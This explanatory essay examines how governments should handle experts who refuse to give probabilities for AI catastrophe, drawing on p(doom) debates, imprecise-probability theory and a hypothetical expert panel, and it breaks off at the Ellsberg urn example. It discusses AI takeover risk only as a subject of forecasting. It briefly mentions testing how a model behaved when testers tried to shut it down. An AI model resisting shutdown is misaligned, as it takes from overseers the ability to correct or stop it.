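# How policy processes should handle experts who refuse to give probabilities

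## Expert probabilities in policy, and the experts who withhold them

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a danger that has never occurred. They often start by asking experts how likely it is, and officials usually want a number. Many experts give one, but others join the panel or open the survey and then decline, and they aren't always the people who know least. Artificial intelligence has made these refusals hard to ignore. Legislators now ask researchers how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity. There are no past cases to count, and the answers range from a fraction of a percent to near certainty, while some well-placed people give no figure.

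### What a number means for something that happens once

When an insurer says that 5% of drivers will crash next year, the figure is based on how often similar drivers have crashed before. Nobody has such a record for an event like human extinction, so a probability for it describes how strongly a person believes it will happen. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and put it on a scale from 0 (certain it won't happen) to 1 (certain it will), so a credence of 0.05 is the same as 5%.

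The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the bets they would take. If you would pay up to 5 cents, and no more, for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is about 5%. Bets work poorly for the end of the world, since no winner could collect, but you can instead compare the catastrophe with drawing a red ball blind from an urn of 100 balls. With one red ball in the urn, you might think the catastrophe is likelier, and with fifty, you might think the red ball is. If the two seem equally likely at some number in between, that percentage is your point probability, a single number for how likely you think the event is. But someone might be unable to tell which is likelier anywhere between 1 and 30 red balls, and philosophers disagree about whether that person has failed to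 introspect properly or is being perfectly rational.

Two people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake, because they may have different evidence or weigh it differently. A single outcome doesn't settle who was right, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes occur, but one can check a long run of forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made vague experts checkable by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the event would kill everyone. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a newer project that Tetlock belongs to, partly avoids this problem. Its automated forecasters also predict smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, which people would survive to observe and might learn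 from about the larger ones.

### Why officials want a number

Some official purposes require much less information about probability than others. To rank dangers, an official needs only their order, and an expert who says that AI worries her more than asteroids has supplied part of that order without giving a number. Applying a threshold takes more information. If a cabinet resolves to act once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, it needs to know whether the chance is above 1%, but not whether it is 5% or 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a similar argument that even a 5% chance of killing every human being would be far more than anyone needs to justify shutting down the whole field of AI at once. Someone who accepts that argument has little reason to dispute the exact figure.

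Weighing costs against benefits requires the most from the expert. Suppose a regulation costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit is the probability of the catastrophe times $1 trillion, so it pays for itself if that probability is above 1%, the break-even probability. Real policies rarely eliminate a risk, though, and the benefit of reducing one depends on the size of the reduction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of a little over eight billion, whether the risk starts at 2% or at 40%. Gowers presents the 0.1% as a hypothetical, and says in the same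 essay that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position on the risk.

The overall chance of disaster, which is the number experts usually give, may not be the number the official needs. A footnote in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives an example. One person might think catastrophe very likely because the world mostly can't prevent it, while another might think it just as likely because the world could prevent it but won't. Both would give the same probability, but the first belief implies that regulation is close to pointless, and the second implies that it is enormously valuable.

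### p(doom) and the dispute of September 2026

AI researchers use the slang term "p(doom)" for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* warns that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the definition. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. Either figure could appear in a table as "Christiano's p(doom)", so a probability of AI catastrophe means very little until somebody states which harm it covers and by when.

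For years, experts discussed this mostly among themselves. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote of colleagues' belief that AI "could" kill all humans and gave his own estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Members of Congress reacted within days, and one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that they should "act with urgency".

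Coverage of Hubinger's estimate quickly dropped its qualifications. Hubinger had written "greater than 10%", but the headline of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the figure as 10%, although the article adds that Hubinger considered current risks low. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) was written to get readers to treat such figures with more care. It quotes the post accurately, but a few lines later it restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shortens the deadline by about six years and makes the claim much stronger.

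The 10% figure caused alarm even though well-known people had been saying similar things for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that AI labs and the public interpret the number differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The public hears a safety alarm, as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) comes close to confirming the point about labs. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, but says he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure highlights how many fundamental debates remain open.

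However, an estimate of 10% can express more than "I have very little idea". Someone who says 10% rather than 0.1% is still making a claim about the world, and Hubinger's "greater than" sets a lower bound, which is an odd way to express ignorance. But if an expert's 10% does mean only "I have very little idea", an official shouldn't multiply it by eight billion lives. A listener can't tell from the number alone which the expert means.

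Critics went further and said the number should never have appeared. The engineer Jake Gold argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that in this case there is little of either. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the epidemiologists of the COVID years, who had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare, with AI researchers, who have never observed an extinction and have no record of predicting one. It describes the researchers' figures as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment." That is a fair description, but any credence for an unprecedented event has to be built that way. Gold recommends warning people in words and leaving the number out. I doubt many officials would find that more useful, because "serious risk" might mean 0.1% to one reader and 30% to another.

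Numbers at least let people find out that they disagree. Harford reports that AIRO's forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a tenth of the world's population by 2050 at less than 5%. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, with a deadline about fourteen years earlier. Because extinction is a worse event and the deadline is sooner, anyone who holds Hubinger's view must also give AIRO's event a probability above 10%. The two forecasts contradict each other, and nobody could have seen this if both sides had only called the risk "serious".

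A month after the posts, on 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council held a hearing on AI, with ten bills to consider. Coxon testified that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of advanced AI on the current path. Another witness, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also answered questions but "could not put a number on the worst-case risk", according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Council members therefore had a verbal estimate from one witness, a numerical estimate from another, and none from the companies' current staff.

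### Risk, uncertainty and probabilities without numbers

Doubts about whether such numbers exist at all are about a century old. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. Risk covers chances that people can calculate from the symmetry of a die, or estimate from records of many similar cases. In Knight's example, a champagne maker can't say which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. Uncertainty covers situations too unlike any others to group and count, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge a factory. Knight thought the manufacturer still forms an estimate, perhaps also some opinion of how good it is, and acts. But he denied that this estimate has the same standing as the champagne maker's. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty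 where no well-founded probability is available, and extinction through AI seems about as clear a case as one could find.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, describing how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Sometimes this support can be given a number, as with dice. Sometimes one can say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes one can't even rank them. Keynes gives the example of setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He held that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and that it is then sensible to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella rather than waste time debating it.

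If Knight is right about what's missing, the experts on a panel could eventually get the number from a longer record of similar cases. If Keynes is right, an expert might have all the evidence anyone could want and still have no number to report, yet be able to compare one danger with another. Ramsey's proposal about bets was partly a reply to Keynes, and philosophers still disagree about the question.

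### Points, ranges and refusals

Public statements about AI show most of the forms an answer can take. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a point probability of 99.99%. In 2023, Jan Leike of Anthropic gave a range by agreeing with an interviewer's guess of "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". That range is wide but excludes some values, unlike the range from 0% to 100%, which statisticians call vacuous. The 2011 answer from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is harder to classify. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" might be a range, or it might be two guesses that depend on something Legg left unstated.

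A refuser is an expert who takes part but declines to give a point probability. The term does not cover people who never answered the invitation. A refuser may still offer a comparison, a range or reasons. For example, Axios reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but added that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Experts who refuse to give probabilities differ less from those who give them than a table of their answers suggests. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, but has also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Another expert with the same doubts might have declined to give a number. Experts withhold numbers for various reasons, some of which have little to do with how much they know.

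### A panel of ten

Suppose a ministry asks ten experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and asks all of them about the same harm over the same fixed period. The experts are invented, and their answers are these:

| Expert | First answer | When the ministry asks again |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | – |
| B | 0.5% | – |
| C | 2% | – |
| D | 5% | – |
| E | 10% | – |
| F | 20% | – |
| G | refuses | 1–30% |
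| H | refuses | 0.01–5% |
| I | refuses | comparisons only |
| J | refuses | nothing |

Most ministries would not ask the four experts again. After the first round, the official with an "expert estimate" box to fill in has six numbers and four blanks, and the easiest course is to drop G, H, I and J. The remaining six answers have a median of 3.5% and a mean of about 6.3%. A briefing note will probably attribute one of these figures to "the panel", although four of its ten members never agreed to either.

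The other option is to invent numbers for the four. An analyst might enter 50% for each of them, treating not knowing as a coin toss, which raises the median of the ten to 15%. Another might assume that worried experts would have said so and enter 0%, which gives a median of 0.3%. The two medians differ by a factor of fifty only because the analysts made different assumptions.

Both courses also waste information the refusers could have given the ministry. For the regulation with a break-even probability of 1%, G won't name a single number but, when asked for a range, gives one that lies entirely at or above 1%, which is all the ministry needed from G. H's range runs from well below 1% to well above it, so H's answer leaves the decision open.

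## The reasons experts give for refusing

The ministry's table has the same word, "refuses", beside G, H, I and J, but the four may have had quite different reasons. Experts who decline to put a number on an AI catastrophe give roughly five:

- No known method can justify any particular number.
- The question has no single answer, because the risk depends on what governments and companies do.
- The expert has no belief precise enough for a number to describe.
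- Other people will misuse the number or read too much into it.
- The expert lacks the skill to estimate such things.

These reasons are easy to confuse, since an expert with any of them might just say "nobody knows". Some experts who say this have no precise belief, but one who is worried about headlines may well have a number and be keeping it private.

### No method can justify the number

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most thorough case for refusing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think people who forecast an AI catastrophe owe readers evidence too. They accept that unique events can in principle have probabilities, but argue that nobody has justified the particular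 numbers given for AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might try to do so: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Statisticians call a set of similar past cases a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that choosing one always takes some intuition, but the choice matters more for some events than for others. An insurer's estimate of the chance of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which is good enough for insurance. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock notes that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these tells us whether anyone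 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can answer that governments also have to consider other dangers with almost no precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet analysts still estimate the chance of another nuclear attack, partly because doing so makes them ask what would raise or lower it. Forecasters have also done well on events that looked unusual at the time. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine reached 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, and countries invade their neighbours fairly often. People forecasting AI have no such history to work from, so the example does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's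 argument.

A good theory can sometimes support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help physicists work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

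Extrapolation can also fail when there is plenty of data. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a curve relating the size of an attack to its rarity. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the curve fits attacks across three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the curve bent downwards even slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

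A forecaster might accept all this and still object that governments can't attend only to dangers they know how to measure. A ministry that accepted only well-founded probabilities would study asteroids and ignore AI, however plausible the arguments about AI were. That seems a poor way to choose, and avoiding it is probably the best reason to ask experts for probabilities based on their judgement.

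Narayanan and Kapoor consider such judgements to be guesses. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

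Estimates haven't converged since then. Hubinger's figure, for example, conflicts with AIRO's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think forecasters' past records can settle such disputes, partly because they calculate that habitually exaggerating tiny risks would barely affect those records.

Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to trust any average, but one expert's numbers can still be useful. Suppose an expert puts extinction through AI at one in a million, and says she would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The chance of extinction can't be smaller than the chance of extinction by way of such an attack:

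P(extinction) ≥ P(attack) × P(extinction given the attack)

Her figures imply that the attack has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. An official can ask her whether she believes that, and others can argue about it using what they know of power grids. If she had said "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried", no one could have worked out that limit.

The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using guesses. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download. The people who would lose from it are entitled to an explanation, and an expert's guess of 10% is a weak one. An expert who accepts this argument could consistently give a colleague a number but refuse to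 give it to a ministry.

This step is the easiest to dispute. One reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about how likely an unprecedented event is, and they give no number for it, though they promise the argument in a later essay. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to run the risk, and it isn't obvious why only the people being restricted are owed a justification.

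Governments already restrict trade in nuclear materials without calculating the chance of nuclear war from past frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that everyone agrees what a nuclear bomb does, whereas people still dispute whether AI could escape human control. They seem right that a number alone can't justify coercion. But officials can also publish reasons that opponents of a restriction can examine, such as how a model behaved when testers tried to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for this.

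People inside AI companies sometimes give the same reason. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said of the chance of extinction, "It's not zero", and added, "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Hinton has the same doubt but gives a figure anyway.

### The risk depends on what people do

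Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about as alarmed by AI as anyone in the field, but he wishes people would stop trading p(doom) figures. He listed five objections in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. One is that the figure you want is "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom if people take a particular action.

An expert might think the chance of catastrophe is 30% without an international treaty and 5% with one, and give the treaty a 40% chance of happening. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. An official who is deciding whether to support the treaty needs the 30% and the 5%, and can't recover either from the 20%. The 20% also depends on a guess about what officials like this one will do, so if they sign the treaty because they are alarmed by that figure, the expert's estimate drops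 to 5%.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor thought probabilities of AI catastrophe were entirely useless because the risk can't be separated from human action. For asteroids, one can ask how likely an impact is if nobody deflects anything. For climate change, one can imagine a world in which nobody cuts emissions on purpose. But without human action, there would be no AI. It is also hard to imagine companies building AI without making it safer, because customers want products that do what they're told. All this is true, but it only rules out a natural baseline. An official choosing between two laws can ask about the risk under each, without knowing the risk in a world with no safety efforts.

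Yudkowsky also objects that people who give the same number may have wildly different models. Two experts who both say 20% might disagree about whether the treaty would help, or might have different events in mind. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For a flood, these would be the chance of high water, the value of the houses and the share of that value the water would destroy. Benthall complains that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to human extinction. The ministry can deal with much of this by defining its terms before it asks for probabilities.

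Yudkowsky would prefer to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* found problems with this too. One asked whose policy it was, and another asked whether "prevent" meant a 10% chance of extinction, 1% or none. A third compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next 50 years. An expert can't really answer without deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the question still involves probability. But the answer would still show what the expert thinks would help.

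### No belief that a number would fit

Some experts doubt that they have a probability to report. Yudkowsky describes these beliefs as "pretty rough log-odds" and thinks that forcing one's intuitions into that form "may do violence to your own mind". The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so multiplying the odds by ten always adds the same amount. If an expert's feeling is near 10% but the odds could easily be ten times higher or lower, it covers about 1% to 53%, and writing down only "10%" leaves out most of what the expert could have told you.

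One person replied on X that Yudkowsky had helped start the fashion for p(doom) by describing humanity's chances of success in log-odds in an earlier essay. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The distinction is valid, because you can believe that a treaty would double the odds of survival without having any idea what the odds are.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a similar reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said he has no p(doom) number because one would imply "a level of precision that is not there", but that the risk is definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible. Lack of precision is a good reason not to give a point probability, but it doesn't rule out a range such as G's 1–30%, which doesn't imply much precision. Hassabis also wants perhaps ten times more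 research to define the risks more precisely. That suggests he is in Knight's position, where an expert lacks evidence, rather than Keynes's, where an expert might have no number however much evidence arrived.

Some evidence suggests that many people have no stable probability for extinction until somebody asks for one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates in the US for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up described by titotal, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen. Experts who have thought about AI for years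 would probably move less than these members of the public. Still, a ministry shouldn't assume that an expert who gives a probability had one in mind before being asked.

### What happens to the number afterwards

Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, declined to give a p(doom) when an interviewer asked for one. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes two reasons. Nanda was "not particularly confident in my answer", and thought that the custom of asking for quick estimates "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". The words "my answer" suggest that Nanda had an answer in mind, but a survey would have recorded the refusal as a blank, the same as for someone who had never formed an opinion.

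Yudkowsky's harshest objection is also about how people use the numbers. In the thread, he compares p(doom) to "some sort of weird astrological sign" that people use to tell each other what kind of person they are. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the same, and say that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment in the AI safety community. Harford lists other motives for forecasting that have little to do with accuracy, including making conversation, getting attention and building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the predictions that came true.

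Officials can misread a number even when the expert meant it sincerely. Shendruk thinks Hubinger's 10% lent authority to the claim because it sounded scientific, as though Hubinger knew something the public didn't. Misreading can also make people too calm. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described having a p(doom) of only 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report this, would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

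Refusing doesn't always protect an expert from being misquoted. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave pre-trial testimony in December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him mentioning an estimate of 25% by the economist Daron Acemoglu and then naming several leading figures whose numbers are "all in this range". One of them is Hassabis, who had told Fridman less than five months earlier that he didn't have a number. An expert who stays silent for fear of being misquoted might do better to give the ministry an answer with its qualifications.

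### Experts who doubt their own skill

Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that most people lack even the elementary training in calibration that they would need to express such a number meaningfully. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen, so about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely will occur. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't guarantee calibration. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which experts on a subject did worse than trained forecasters.

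titotal has an example of how an untrained person can go wrong while trying to be modest. Someone who knows little about supervolcanoes is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a massive eruption in the next 50 years. He feels that 1% would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. An expert who is aware of this danger might reasonably prefer to say nothing.

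Gowers comes close to giving this reason. He agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly, he says, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He says he is not an expert, and that until recently his arguments against extinction risk were the sort that make people who have studied it roll their eyes. Someone like this can still help a panel, for instance by spotting a gap in an argument, even if his own probability would add very little.

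Gold raises the same doubt about people who do give numbers. He points out that Hubinger graduated in 2019, and says that those making such claims often have narrow expertise in alignment without broad experience of biology, infrastructure or government. Few people could meet that standard, because the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how fast AI improves, whether a hostile system could build a weapon, and how governments would respond. A biologist who can't estimate the overall risk may still know a great deal about such a weapon.

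### Refusers can be alarmed or sceptical

Both sceptics and experts who are worried about AI refuse to give probabilities, so a refusal doesn't show that an expert is unworried or is hiding an alarming view. LeCun, who ranks doom well below nuclear war, is one of the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose using such numbers in policy and also oppose restrictions on AI development. Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures, but he believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

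Russell's testimony is the clearest case of an alarmed expert who gives no percentage. A lawyer asked him twice whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. According to PC Gamer, Russell called it "the right question" but said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He did say that people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, roughly the background risk from asteroids. He saw nothing in what experts and company heads were saying to suggest that AI was anywhere near that safe, and concluded that making the systems more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move". Over a decade, his standard allows a risk of about 1 in 10 million, and Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher.

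An analyst who entered the same number for every refuser would therefore badly misstate Russell's view if the number were 0%, and LeCun's if it were 50%. The little that a refuser does say can also mislead. Ibrahim's "not zero" excludes almost nothing, and on its own it would have made her sound unconcerned. But in 2023 she signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be as serious a priority as nuclear war, and Royle reports her saying that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

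### What to do about each reason

A ministry that knows why an expert refused can often get something more useful than a blank.

| Why the expert refuses | What the ministry can ask for |
|---|---|
| No method justifies a number | The expert's evidence and arguments, in writing, for others to check |
| The risk depends on what people do | A separate answer for each policy the ministry is considering |
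| No belief that a number would fit | A range, or a comparison with another danger |
| Fear of misuse | An answer on agreed terms, such as publication only with its qualifications |
| Lack of skill | An answer to the part of the question the expert knows about |

Asking for a range can make matters worse if it doesn't address the expert's reason for refusing. An expert who thinks all such numbers are guesses will see a range as two guesses. An expert who objects that the risk depends on the policy may give a very wide range, because it has to cover cases with and without a treaty. The official may then attribute the width to ignorance, when the expert could have given a fairly narrow range for each case.

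Many experts have more than one reason for refusing. Nanda lacked confidence in the answer and also disliked the custom of asking for it, so a promise of careful publication would have addressed only one of these reasons. The simplest solution is to add a question about reasons to the form, next to the box for the number, and to ask everyone, because some of the six who gave numbers may have the same doubts as those who refused. An official who also saw Hinton's remark about wild guesses would interpret his 10–20% estimate differently.

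Sometimes an expert won't give a number at all. In the example panel, J still declines when the ministry asks again, and further pressure might only produce a figure that J doesn't believe. The ministry should then record that J took part and declined, along with any reason J is willing to give, and leave the probability blank.

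## Whether a rational belief must be a single number

An expert who says her beliefs are too indefinite to express as a number like 5% or 10% may be describing her state of mind accurately. Or she may not have finished thinking, in which case the ministry could reasonably press her for a best guess. Philosophers still disagree about whether a fully rational person could have such indefinite beliefs, but they have worked out fairly precisely what form those beliefs might take.

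### Beliefs with more than one probability

A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every claim a person might consider. It gives 1 to anything certain, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. On the standard view, one such function represents everything a rational person believes. The alternative is to use a set of functions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The lower probability of an event X is the lowest value that any function in the set P gives it, and the upper probability is the highest:

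lower P(X) = inf { p(X) : p in P }

upper P(X) = sup { p(X) : p in P } = 1 − lower P(not X)

("Inf" and "sup" mean the lowest and highest values, or the limits they approach.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee inside one person's head, where each member has a definite opinion about everything.

G, the panel member who gave a range of 1–30% when asked again, might have arrived at it as follows. G thinks a catastrophe can happen only if somebody builds superintelligent AI within the period. G can't narrow the chance of that beyond 10–60%, or the chance of catastrophe afterwards beyond 10–50%. The extreme combinations are these:

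| Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |

G's credal set contains these four possibilities and everything between them. The lower probability of catastrophe is 1% and the upper is 30%, so the probability of no catastrophe ranges from 70% to 99%. When G learns E, G updates every function in the set by the ordinary rule, p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E). If a company proved that it had built superintelligent AI, the first column would become 100% in every row, and G's range for catastrophe would move to 10–50%.

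The two ends of a range leave out much of what is in the set. G can say with complete confidence that catastrophe is less likely than somebody building superintelligent AI, because it is less likely in every row. An official who saw only the ranges might think G couldn't say which was more likely, because G's range for superintelligent AI, 10–60%, overlaps with the range for catastrophe. Economists and computer scientists compare policies in a similar way. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses a framework in which one option is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. For some pairs of options, neither meets this condition, and a decision-maker then needs a further rule to choose between them.

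Being unable to rank two things differs from thinking they are equal. Suppose the ministry asks G whether the catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red, and G can't say. If G thought the two were equally likely, an eleventh red ball would make the draw seem more likely. But G still can't say, and couldn't until more than 30 of the balls were red. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written the most detailed recent case against precise best guesses, gives a similar example in *Should you go with your best guess?* Someone can't tell whether pausing AI development would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely, and gives a little weight to the 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, she has slightly more reason to favour a pause, but that needn't settle the question for her.

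### Other things a range can mean

Officials will often see "1–30%" in a briefing without knowing what sort of range it is, and they may take it for a confidence interval, which statisticians calculate from data. If a biased coin lands heads 830 times in 1,000 tosses, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of landing heads is about 81% to 85%. The coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments. G hasn't run an experiment, and nobody can say how often a range like G's would contain the true value, or whether a true value exists.

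A range can also summarise a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw from an urn where 1% of the balls are red or one where 30% are. Before the flip, your chance of drawing a red ball is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%. If an expert can attach weights to the different probabilities, she can average them into a single number and report it. G, however, has no grounds for choosing one set of weights over another. DiGiovanni makes the same point against averaging a credal set to get a best guess, since there is often no privileged way to choose the weights.

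Disagreement between people also produces ranges. A to F disagree by a factor of 200, from 0.1% to 20%, but each has a definite opinion. Levi argued that one person can be conflicted in the same way as a group, so a credal set can describe either. An official still needs to know whether a range comes from one person or several, because six confident experts who contradict each other can be asked to debate, but that doesn't help with G, whose range comes from one person.

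Levi also distinguished people who have no precise belief from people who have one but can't find it by introspection. More time to think might help the latter produce a number, but it might only help the former explain why they don't have one.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a set of choices that many people make and that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and can bet on the result. If every winning bet pays $90, the bets have these expected values (the prize times the chance of winning it):

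| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | $30 |
| II | blue | $0 to $60 |
| III | red or yellow | $30 to $90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | $60 |

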